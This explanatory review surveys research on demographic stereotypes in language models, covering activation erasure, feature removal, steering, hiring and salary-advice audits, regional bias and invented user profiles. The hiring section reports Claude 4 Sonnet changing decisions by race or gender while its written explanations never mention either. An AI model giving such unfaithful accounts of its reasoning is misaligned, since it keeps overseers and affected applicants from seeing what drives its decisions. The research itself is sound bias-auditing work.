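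The source texts need the same balancing as those for any other group direction. Otherwise, the edit could make the model less sensitive to real differences between applicants in a trait such as carefulness.

### What the edit did to hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks gave models real résumés of information technology workers and changed only the name and pronouns. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. In a simple version of the task, these instructions kept the gaps in interview rates small. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared when the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name and published description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11.

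All the gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Gaps of similar size remained after the researchers deleted the diversity language from Meta's description, which had seemed a likely cause. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the cause either. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's group changed, but its explanations never mentioned race or gender.

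The direction of these gaps affects the choice of method. A model that favours Black applicants may be showing a trained reaction to signs of a minority group, and it isn't applying the usual stereotype of incompetence. Removing only a negative stereotype would leave that reaction in place and might widen the gap. Neutralising the group signal works whichever group the model favours.

The edit reduced all the gaps to below 2.5 points and most to below 1. The edit also worked when the only cue was membership of a college alumni network. Without it, models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The researchers had built the directions without any college cues, so this suggests that college cues affect the decision partly through the same representation of race.

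The drawbacks varied by model. The table shows accuracy on MMLU (a broad set of exam questions) and the share of candidates accepted under realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
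| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, which can explain only part of the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B. Raising the acceptance rate for White candidates to the rate for Black candidates would close a 12-point gap but lift the average by only 6 points. Raising the rate for men to the rate for women would add less, since the gender gaps were generally smaller. The edit must also have made this model more lenient towards everyone. In prompts without an initial bias, acceptance moved by at most 1.8 points, so a test on simple prompts would not have revealed this leniency.

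The study covered two races and two genders, and did not use full job descriptions. It measured decisions and exam scores, but did not test whether the edited models could still tell which group a name suggests. It provides good evidence that erasure can equalise a decision, but little evidence about whether erasure can remove a stereotype without also removing recognition of the group.

### Removing the stereotype and keeping the names

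Shan and Mueller tested that question on Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model lists of eight words and told it to write a label after each. When the words were first names, the model had to give the race or gender usually associated with them. This task was the control, because an intervention that removes only the stereotype should leave the model's ability to do it intact. When the words were occupations, such as "engineer" or "janitor", there was no correct race or gender, so they scored bias as the KL divergence from equal shares. They also asked for the education level of each occupation and compared the answers with US statistics.

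They then looked for sparse autoencoder features to remove, in two ways. Attribution estimates how much a feature f contributes to the answer y:

effect = log p(y | f present) − log p(y | f set to zero).

The correlation method selects the features that are most active when a given group is present. For each method, the researchers set the top 100 features per layer to zero. The race and gender features came from the name task, and the education features came from the education task. The table shows the main results.

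| Features removed | Names labelled correctly | Change in bias for occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Race, by attribution | 94.9% → 92.9% | −34.2% |
| Race, by correlation | 94.9% → 95.2% | +23.6% |
| Race, features found by both methods | 94.9% → 95.1% | +96.0% |
| Gender, by attribution | 87.3% → 88.0% | −6.1% |
| Education, by attribution | no control | +75.5% |
| Education, by correlation | no control | −30.7% |

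For race, removing the features chosen by attribution cut the bias score by about a third and lowered the model's accuracy on names by 2.1%. This is the study's best evidence that the stereotype can be separated from recognition of the group. The choice of features matters a lot, because removing those that simply respond to race made the bias worse.

Attribution-based removal helped with race but seriously damaged the model's answers about education. Afterward, the model answered "Bachelor" for almost everything. The share of bachelor's degrees rose from 75% to 100% for teachers and from 25% to 86% for counsellors, although three quarters of the original answers for counsellors had been master's degrees. Correlation-based removal lowered the score by spreading the answers out, but this isn't always an improvement. For lawyers, the share of doctoral degrees fell from 100% to 43%, and 29%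 of the answers were bachelor's degrees, even though American lawyers normally need a law degree beyond a bachelor's.

### Whether bias and recognition are independent

Shan and Mueller conclude that the mechanisms behind stereotypes and recognition are independent. But they also describe race bias as "deeply entangled" with recognition, and gender bias as easier to separate. For race, these two claims conflict unless at least one is qualified. The results for individual occupations also make the gender claim doubtful.

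For gender, nearly every occupation had exactly the same score before and after the intervention. The paper names three that improved: cook (by 0.59), CEO (0.54) and supervisor (0.54). Averaged over all 41 occupations, these three changes account for 0.041 of the overall fall of 0.042. Each occupation appeared only eight times. If the scores are in bits, a change from eight identical answers to seven against one lowers the score by 0.54, and a change from seven identical answers to six against one lowers it by 0.59. The 6.1% reduction may therefore amount to three changed answers out of about 330.

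Winogender, a separate test, gives better support for gender. It consists of 720 sentences in which a model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of them, the pronoun conflicts with the stereotype of the occupation. Removing attribution features raised accuracy on those 240 from 69.6% to 79.6%. The published totals imply that accuracy on the other 480 stayed at 82% to 83%, as we would expect if the intervention weakened only the stereotype. But removing features found by both methods raised accuracy on the 240 almost as much, to 78.3%, even though it had slightly increased gender bias in the occupation lists. Removing randomly chosen features would help show how much of the gain is specific to gender.

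The fall in race bias was larger and involved more occupations. The scores for engineers, sheriffs, cashiers and developers fell by about 1 or more, while those for janitors, sewers, carpenters and counsellors rose by 0.16 to 0.36. Shan and Mueller take this as evidence that the model stores a separate racial stereotype for each occupation. That may be true, but with eight answers per occupation, one changed answer can move a score by more than 0.3. The rises are worth checking with many more prompts per occupation, but they are not yet good evidence that the intervention moved bias from engineers to janitors.

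A simple change to the prompt produced stronger evidence against the claim of independence. When the model had to write the label before the word instead of after it, every race intervention lowered accuracy on names and increased race bias. Gender bias still fell, but accuracy on names usually fell too.

The race result in the original format counts against strict inseparability, since one intervention weakened the stereotype much more than it weakened recognition. Independence is a stronger claim, which would require the stereotype to disappear without any loss of recognition and the result to hold when the format changes. Shan and Mueller's finding is better described as partial separation in one kind of prompt.

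### Removing one cue and leaving another

Yan and colleagues tested a different kind of selectivity, between two groups in the same conversation. Their dialogues contained cues for two attributes, such as race and gender, and ended with a request for five films. For each attribute, they averaged the difference between activations with and without the cue, then removed the part that overlapped with the other attribute. This gave a direction v of length 1, and they replaced each activation h at selected layers with

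h − α(v·h)v.

At α = 1, this is ordinary ablation. The experiments went up to α = 5, which turns a component of size c into −4c. This reverses the cue's signal and enlarges it, so success at α = 5 doesn't show that removing the signal would have been enough.

The share of recommended films associated with the target attribute fell significantly in seven of the 18 combinations of model, attribute pair and target, and in three of those seven the other attribute was unaffected. The clearest case was Mistral 7B, where removing the gender direction lowered the share of gender-associated films by 0.169 while the share for race changed by 0.004. In Qwen3 8B, removing the race direction lowered the share for race by 0.130 and the share for age by 0.104, so the two attributes were hard to separate.

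MMLU accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points at the strongest setting and 0.6 at ordinary ablation. Telling Mistral to ignore demographics sometimes moved its recommendations towards the cue. But removing gender while leaving race intact doesn't show that the model kept its concept of gender. The study had no equivalent of the name test, and the researchers did not check whether a probe could still find the removed attribute. They note that removing age cues could stop a model from suggesting suitable films to a child.

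Siddique and colleagues built vectors from the stereotype instead of the group, by contrasting stereotyped and less stereotyped answers to the same BBQ question. They used 300 pairs for each type of bias. Since both sides of each pair mention the same people, such a vector should in principle contain little information about the group itself. In Mistral 7B, the vectors raised accuracy on the age questions from 40.5% to 67.3%. MMLU accuracy fell from 50.7% to 46.8%, but it fell further with a fairness instruction (to 34.4%) or with fine-tuning on the same data (to 27.3%).

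The improvement did not extend to every type of bias. On StereoSet, a benchmark that compares the probabilities a model assigns to stereotyped and other sentences, the religion vector lowered the score from 87.6 to 83.5, where 100 is ideal. The BBQ results combine questions that the text answers with questions that it doesn't, so part of the gain may come from the model saying "can't answer" more often.

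### Strengthening the group signal

Models sometimes treat a group's way of writing as a mistake. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six open models (14 to 70 billion parameters) the start of a real tweet in African American English and two possible endings. Most preferred the ending in Standard American English. Translating the tweet into Standard American English first would remove the dialect cue but also replace the writer's voice.

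The researchers instead steered the models towards the dialect by adding the average difference in activations between 7,000 dialect tweets and their standard translations. To choose which layers to steer, they added noise to the dialect words and restored the original activations one layer at a time. They steered at the four layers where restoring the activations most strengthened the preference for a matching ending.

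Steering raised the share of matching endings after dialect text by 18 to 24 percentage points (from 39.3% to 58.3% in Phi-4, for example). After standard text, the share changed by less than 3 points. Scores on MMLU and a set of maths problems changed by no more than 2.5 points, though Phi-3 became noticeably worse at predicting standard English. Three native speakers from the research team compared 200 pairs of continuations without knowing which were steered. They judged the steered version a better match for the dialect 73.0% of the time and the original 9.8%. They also judged that the steered text was exaggerated less often than the original (5.1% against 35.2%), so the method did not simply produce a caricature.

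These results mainly concern what the models write, and a model could imitate a dialect well but still judge its speakers less competent. The closest evidence on judgment comes from sentiment labels. In Phi-4, the share of tweets given the same label in both dialects rose from 74% to 86%. In Llama 3.1 70B, it rose from 51% to 65%, so the dialect still changed the label for about a third of tweets.

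### The argument that ignoring race increases bias

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason to be wary of erasure. It argues that safety training can suppress a racial stereotype only if the model recognises that race is involved.

Researchers compared Llama 3 70B before and after chat and safety training. In explicit questions, the model had to say whether it agreed that "black" goes with negative words, guilt or weapons. In an implicit task, it had to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". Training reduced biased answers to the explicit questions from 49.6% to 8.1%. But in the implicit task, the rate at which the model paired "black" with the negative word rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. An unbiased model would do so about half the time.

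This appears to happen because the trained model represents "black" and "white" as colours. In the smaller 8B version, the researchers copied the activations for these words from the implicit task into a question asking whether a word refers to race or colour. The score was the rise in the probability of "color" minus the rise in the probability of "race". The trained model scored 0.188, almost the same as when the prompt explicitly mentioned colour (0.189). With names that suggest a race, it scored −0.345. The untrained model scored close to zero on the implicit task, which means it favoured neither interpretation.

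Making the 8B model represent "black" and "white" as racial terms reduced the biased pairings. Replacing the words' activations with ones from "Race: black and white" lowered the rate from 97.3% to 71.2%, and worked best in the early layers. Fine-tuning on 431 examples about race lowered it to 42.4%. Limiting the fine-tuning to the early layers also lowered explicit bias, from 61.1% to 11.5%. Fine-tuning all the layers raised the rate at which the model failed to give a direct answer from 0.7% to 16.8%.

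The activation result is easier to interpret than the fine-tuning result, because the fine-tuning examples described racial disparities and so taught the model more than what the words mean. However, the researchers still did not identify the safety mechanism that recognizing the group is supposed to trigger.

A bigger difficulty is that the implicit task may not measure racial bias. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased if someone could plausibly read it as racial, but a model that pairs "black" with "revolver" may be treating "black" as a colour and making no judgment about Black people. When the task used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the trained 70B model made the biased pairing only 38.5% of the time, which is below the neutral rate. The experiment shows that safety training can fail on ambiguous words in Llama 3, but not that a model treats people worse when it fails to register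 their race.

In the hiring results, by contrast, neutralising race reduced the gaps. The two findings are compatible if the behaviour learned in safety training depends on recognising the group, while other associations influence the answer by a different route. An edit that blocks recognition but leaves that route intact could then do harm. This is a good reason to test an edited model with indirect cues, as Karvonen and Marks did with colleges.

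### Choosing a method and checking the result

These steps assume access to the model's activations. With a closed model, a user can only change the prompt or the input text.

1. List the inputs the system will receive and ask whether the correct output ever depends on the group. If it never does, as in résumé screening, use erasure.
2. If it sometimes does, separate the tasks where possible. A company could apply the edit while a model scores applicants and switch it off when the model translates their letters.
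3. If a single task needs the group, try selective removal. Choose features or directions by their effect on the stereotyped answer, since features that merely respond to the group made race bias worse in Gemma-2-9B.
4. If the model treats the group's language as an error, try steering towards that language before removing anything.
5. For erasure, start with the midpoint edit. Plain ablation is simpler but can break a model whose activations have a large shared offset.

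The usual record of a steering run still applies. The table adds the checks whose expected results depend on the method.

| Check | After erasure | After selective removal |
|---|---|---|
| The same person with only the group changed | No gap in the decision | No gap in the stereotyped trait |
| Naming the group from names and other cues | Close to guessing | As accurate as before |
| Newly trained probes for the group, linear and nonlinear | Close to guessing | As accurate as before |
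| Questions whose answer depends on the group | Likely errors, so keep them away from the edited model | As accurate as before |
| Overall rate of favourable decisions | Changes only as far as closing the gap requires | The same |

An edited model may treat groups equally in its decisions and still recognise the group. That can be acceptable in hiring, but the group information can still influence responses to other prompts, so the gap in decisions between groups needs regular retesting. If selective removal of the stereotype also weakens recognition of the group, the method is in effect erasing the group information too.

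Each check should use cues that were not used to build the intervention, and should include at least one prompt that reverses the order of label and item. A result for a single occupation or group should be based on far more than eight answers, since even with 200, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

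## Checking whether stereotypes reach a model's decisions

Researchers can't probe, steer or edit a closed commercial model, so they must rely on its replies. If two users from different groups get the same advice, the model may not have detected the difference between them, or it may have detected it without changing its advice. Asking the model what it inferred about each user helps distinguish these two cases.

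### A test with two invented users

*What gives you away*, a LessWrong post about how models form impressions of users, describes a test of this kind from August 2026. Two invented users chatted with a model for several turns without stating their class. One mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and the other mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both then asked the same salary question. The author waited until the model had answered before asking it what income it thought the user had.

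Asking about income first could have changed the advice. But the advice can also change the income estimate. Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated about $85,000 for the user who couldn't heat the apartment, which seems high, and it had just recommended a salary of $145,000. Asking the two questions in separate copies of the conversation avoids both problems. A fuller version of the test would go like this:

1. Choose a question whose right answer doesn't depend on the group, and include the facts that do matter. The salary questions in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) give the job title, company, location, education and experience.
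2. Write conversations that differ only in their cues. Yan and colleagues started from 50 scenarios and wrote five user messages for each, with one cue per message and the same topic throughout. They also shuffled the order of the cues. A neutral version without cues shows which user's advice moved.
3. Copy each conversation at that point. Ask for advice in one copy, ask about the user's group in another, and ask how competent or careful the user seems in a third.
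4. Repeat this many times with other cues and scenarios, then again with the group stated outright.

| | Advice is the same | Advice differs |
|---|---|---|
| Model names the right group | The group probably doesn't affect this answer | The group may affect it, but check topic and style |
| Model doesn't name the group | The cues may have failed, so the test shows little | Something else in the text may be responsible |

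Stating the user's group outright helps researchers interpret a null result. In Weeber and colleagues' salary questions, the advice differed by $5,300 to $7,800 between users who said they were 18 to 34 and those who said they were 55 or over. The difference was under $100 when only a name signalled the user's age.

The test can't show when the model made an inference. A model asked about a user's income processes the whole conversation again, so it may work out the user's class only then.

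### Salary advice and book recommendations

The August 2026 experiments began with three small open models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B. Steering them towards higher socioeconomic status raised their salary recommendations by 141%, which would turn a $60,000 recommendation into about $145,000. The models also recommended higher salaries to men and used less motivational language when a woman asked whether to apply for a job.

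The author then tested GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 with prompts alone. Stereotypes were easy to find when these models wrote fiction. Surgeons and chief executives were usually men, and nurses were usually women. A character named José earned about $42,000, while one named Wei earned about $111,000. The models applied such associations to users much less consistently.

| Request | What differed between users | Result |
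|---|---|---|
| Salary advice | Signs of wealth or hardship | In Gemini, about $147,500 against $145,000 |
| Help with a budget | Names such as José and Wei | The same assumed income, $4,000 a month |
| Chest symptoms | Names suggesting gender and ethnicity | All 40 replies advised seeking medical evaluation |
| A book recommendation | Emojis and exclamation marks, or a blunt style | More romance for the first, more science fiction and thrillers for the second |
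| Travel ideas | Feminine or masculine style | More on safety and wellness for the first, more on adventure and nightlife for the second |

Gemini put the wealthier user's income at $800,000 to $1 million, roughly ten times its estimate for the other user, but its salary advice to the two users differed by only about 2%. Claude showed the same general pattern. GPT-5.6 declined to estimate an income, though it cited "Aspen" and "boarding school" as cues.

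These results are suggestive at best. The medical test had 40 replies across at least six names, and the author gives no margins of error for any comparison. The two salary conversations also differed in topic. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that a conversation's topic predicted salary advice better than the user's group did, so even the 2% may have little to do with class.

The book result has a similar problem, because a playful message might call for a lighter book whoever sent it. *What gives you away* includes a small test of this in Llama-3.2-3B. A user asked how to stay calm during turbulence, and a probe gave a probability of 0.88 that the user was a man. After one emoji was added, the probe gave a probability of 0.90 that the user was a woman, and the reply focused more on anxiety and reassurance. Steering the model back towards "male" while keeping the emoji reversed the change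 in the reply. This is good evidence that the model's reading of gender affected that reply, but it is a single example from a small model.

### Whether post-training restrains the associations

The author's explanation is that post-training, the further training that turns a model of text into a chatbot, leaves the associations in place but changes when they may influence a reply. They have little effect on medical advice or replies about salaries, where acting on them would look like discrimination, and more effect on replies about books and holidays, where it looks like personalisation.

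This fits the theory in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) that models learn to simulate many characters during their initial training, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. Such a model would still need its stereotypes to write other characters, even if the assistant seldom acted on them. But the theory doesn't predict which requests would lead the assistant to act on them.

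The comparison between small and large models can't test the explanation because the author steered the small models but gave the large ones only cues. Steering can push a concept much further than a mention of Aspen does. The small models may also have had post-training. A fairer comparison would give both sets of models the same conversations.

There are several other ways to explain the results:

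- **The question fixes the answer.** A job has a market salary whoever asks about it, whereas a request for a book leaves almost everything open. A model could give similar salary advice to everyone without any training against discrimination.
- **The model infers class only when asked.** In that case there was nothing to restrain when it gave the advice.
- **Other instructions take priority.** *System prompts vs partner adaptation in LLMs* describes a model that was told to help young children. Its reasoning noted that the user was clearly an adult, but it kept to simple words anyway. Failing to act on an inference therefore doesn't require a specific rule about stereotypes.

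A much better test would use an open model with versions from before and after post-training. A researcher could train class and gender probes on both versions and read them as each model starts its advice. If the explanation is right, the readings should be about equally strong in both. Steering along the probes' directions should then change salary advice much less after post-training, while still changing book recommendations. To rule out the first alternative, the salary question should be as open-ended as the book question, for example "What should I earn?"

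### A larger test of career advice

A much larger study, *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026), found that gender does affect salary advice. It used 80,000 queries to Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in which the job candidates differed only in first name and pronouns. All four models recommended higher salaries for men. The gap ranged from $1,594 in Llama to $15,915 in Claude. In an earlier set of 6,000 queries that stated the candidate's gender, the gap was $2,408.

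This contradicts the August experiments less than it first appears to. Gemini's 2% difference was $2,500, about the same as the gap in the earlier set of queries. A few conversations aren't enough to distinguish a gap of that size from zero. A common rule is that an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% level requires about 16/d² answers per group, where d is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the answers. Born and colleagues report values of d from 0.14 to 0.56, so a researcher would need about 50 to 800 answers per group, depending on the model.

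However, the result may not apply to all salary questions. Weeber and colleagues found no significant salary gap between men and women with any of their six cues, even when users stated their gender. The two studies used different models and questions. Pronouns also signal gender more clearly than a signature, which may be why advice in the August experiments didn't change when a request was signed "Emily" or "Michael".

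Born and colleagues also asked the models to rank 25 things a candidate could negotiate. The odds that a model ranked remote work as more important were 2.32 times as high for women as for men. The same ratio was 2.26 for parental leave, 0.63 for help with relocation and 0.61 for company shares. None of the prompts mentioned children or preferences. The researchers then asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each item with a caregiver or a breadwinner. The more people associated an item with caregiving, the more the models tended to favour it for women (rank correlation 0.71).

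These rankings are a problem for the idea that a model can safely use group associations for preferences. Whether someone wants remote work or shares is a preference, but the choice also affects their earnings. The same problem arises with GPT-5's career suggestions, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found to vary with a user's favourite sport.

### Trait ratings and choices between people from 34 regions

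To learn whether a trait stereotype affects a model's decisions, a researcher needs to measure both in the same model. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (Di, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) measured both for China's 34 provincial-level regions. Six models rated each region's residents from 1 to 5 on four warmth traits, such as friendliness, and four competence traits, such as capability. The models also chose between two people who differed only in region, in nine tasks covering education, work and social life. The researchers tested every pair of regions in both orders and ran everything five times.

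Regions with higher warmth ratings tended to have lower competence ratings in all six models. The correlations ranged from −0.16 to −0.56, and only GPT-5.4's was not significant. For example, GPT-5.4 rated people from Sichuan 4.7 for friendliness and 3.9 for capability, and people from Shanghai 2.8 and 4.6. Competence ratings rose with a region's economic output, with an average correlation of 0.81, while warmth ratings fell slightly.

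The choices varied even more. In 20 of the 54 combinations of model and task, the model chose one region in every comparison and another in none. The format exaggerates the variation because the models had to pick someone, so even a very slight preference can produce a score of 100% if it is consistent.

In the work tasks, the model also judges which of two people is more likely to have a certain job, such as physician or cleaner, rather than whom to hire, so it could reasonably use real differences between regions. The trust task is a better test because the model chooses whom to put in charge of an important matter and is told that the two people have the same ability and record.

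Di and colleagues don't report how well the ratings predict the choices, but they publish all the scores, so anyone can calculate it. The table gives the approximate correlation, across the 34 regions, between each rating of a region and how often the model chose that region in the trust task.

| Model | Trustworthiness rating | Capability rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.1 | 0.6 |
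| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In four of the six models, capability ratings were a better predictor of whom the model would trust than trustworthiness ratings were. GPT-5.4 gave Beijing and Henan the same trustworthiness rating, 3.0, the lowest of any region. But when choosing whom to put in charge of an important matter, it chose the person from Beijing in 97% of comparisons and the person from Henan in 6%. Being put in charge may suggest competence more than honesty. Wealth could also affect both the capability ratings and the choices, so the correlations don't show that one caused the other. Still, the results show that a trait rating can be a poor guide to a decision, even when the two seem to measure the same thing.

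### When stereotypes and decisions point in opposite directions

Sometimes a model favours the group it rates lower. GLM-5.2 gave people from Beijing the maximum capability rating of 5.0 and people from Xinjiang, a much poorer region, 3.0. When it had to nominate one of two otherwise identical students for an international exchange, it chose the student from Xinjiang in all of that student's comparisons and the student from Beijing in only 15% of theirs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave Tibet its lowest capability rating but chose the Tibetan student in 97% of comparisons. Qwen, Gemini and Claude hardly ever chose the Tibetan student.

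One plausible reason is that GLM and DeepSeek treat an exchange place as help for people with fewer opportunities, so a low capability rating could even make a student more likely to be chosen. The hiring bias in favour of Black and female candidates that Karvonen and Marks found may have a similar cause.

A decision can therefore combine a stereotype with a separate reaction to the group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model rates one group half a point lower than another on competence, and that each point changes the chance of selection by 10 percentage points. The stereotype lowers the group's chance by 5 percentage points. If the model also adds 12 percentage points because the group is disadvantaged, the group's chance ends up 7 percentage points higher than the other group's. Auditors who looked only at decisions would conclude that the model favours the group and miss the stereotype,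 while those who looked only at traits would wrongly predict that the model disfavours it.

Whether a model favours a group can also depend on the task. It might favour the group when awarding a scholarship, where disadvantage seems relevant, but disfavour it when choosing someone to run a project. Researchers should therefore report trait ratings and decisions separately and test more than one kind of decision.

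### Invented user profiles

A model can also add details about a person that no cue supports. *The Personalization Mirage* gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users, such as a job and a hobby. The models then did six tasks for each user, including choosing a birthday gift and describing the user's apartment. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted 143,616 claims about the users by how well the three facts supported them. A human who checked 400 of these labels agreed with about 90%.

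Between 35% and 49% of each model's claims had no adequate support. On average, 10.5% of claims relied on a stereotype and 31.1% were made up. The unsupported share was 27% in the gift task, where a model could use a stated hobby, and 58% in the apartment task, where stereotypes were also most common, at about 20% of claims. These figures partly reflect what the tasks demanded, since nobody can describe an apartment from a job and a hobby without inventing something.

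When asked directly what the three facts implied about a user, the same models made incorrect inferences only 0.7% to 4.6% of the time. The two-user test may therefore miss stereotypes if it relies on direct questions, since a model that answers "What do you know about this user?" cautiously may still assume much more when it writes something for them. It helps to also make an indirect request, such as asking for a description of the user's home, in another copy of the conversation.

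Invented details matter more when an assistant stores them, because a guess based on a stereotype could then affect later advice in the same way as something the user had said. In a small pilot with two users and eight rounds of conversation, GPT-5.5's stored profile grew to an average of 125 inferred attributes. The growth isn't surprising, since the prompt told the models to retain earlier attributes. One user's profile still included "urban professional lifestyle" after that user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. *The Personalization Mirage* recommends labelling each stored item as stated, inferred from evidence or generated without evidence, and treating unsupported items as guesses.

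### Useful personalisation or unfair treatment

People disagree about whether an assistant should adapt to a user's likely group. The case for adapting is that groups differ in what they need and want, and most users give an assistant little information. A woman who says she is travelling alone may want safety advice she didn't think to request. If the assistant recommends a novel the user doesn't want, the user can ask for another.

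Advice that isn't adapted to the user isn't necessarily neutral either, because some assistants may write for a man when the user's gender is unknown. *What gives you away* reports that its gender probe gave a neutral message a 94% probability of coming from a man, and that the phrase "as a mum of three" lowered this only to about 50%. A reader later commented that the bias might lie in the probe, but the model also answered "male" 78% of the time when asked directly after a neutral message.

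One argument against letting stereotypes shape a model's advice is that people differ from the average of their group. A father who wants parental leave and a woman who wants company shares both get worse advice from the models that Born and colleagues tested. They are unlikely to notice, because each sees only one version of the advice. The effects can also accumulate, since later raises often build on a starting salary.

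Adapting to a group label may not bring a model closer to the group. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, gave 23 open models the demographic profiles of real people who had judged texts for qualities such as offensiveness. The profiles moved the models' judgments towards those of majority groups and away from those of minority groups. The task was to predict judgments rather than give advice, but the result weakens the argument that a label helps a model serve minorities.

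Much of the dispute disappears when users state what they need. Someone who asks about returning to work after having a baby should get advice about parental leave, and someone who asks for a romance novel should get one. Both sides can accept this because the assistant relies on what the person said instead of a guess about their group.

When the user has given no relevant information, the stakes seem a better guide to whether an assistant should guess than whether the question is about a preference. Guessing which novel someone would like does little harm. In a job negotiation, where more is at stake, an assistant can mention both parental leave and company shares to everyone and ask one question about which matters more, which still leaves room for personal advice. Travel safety is harder, because some risks differ by gender and a warning can be valuable even to someone who didn't ask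 for it. Giving every traveller the same basic safety information would keep most of that value without assuming that only women are anxious.
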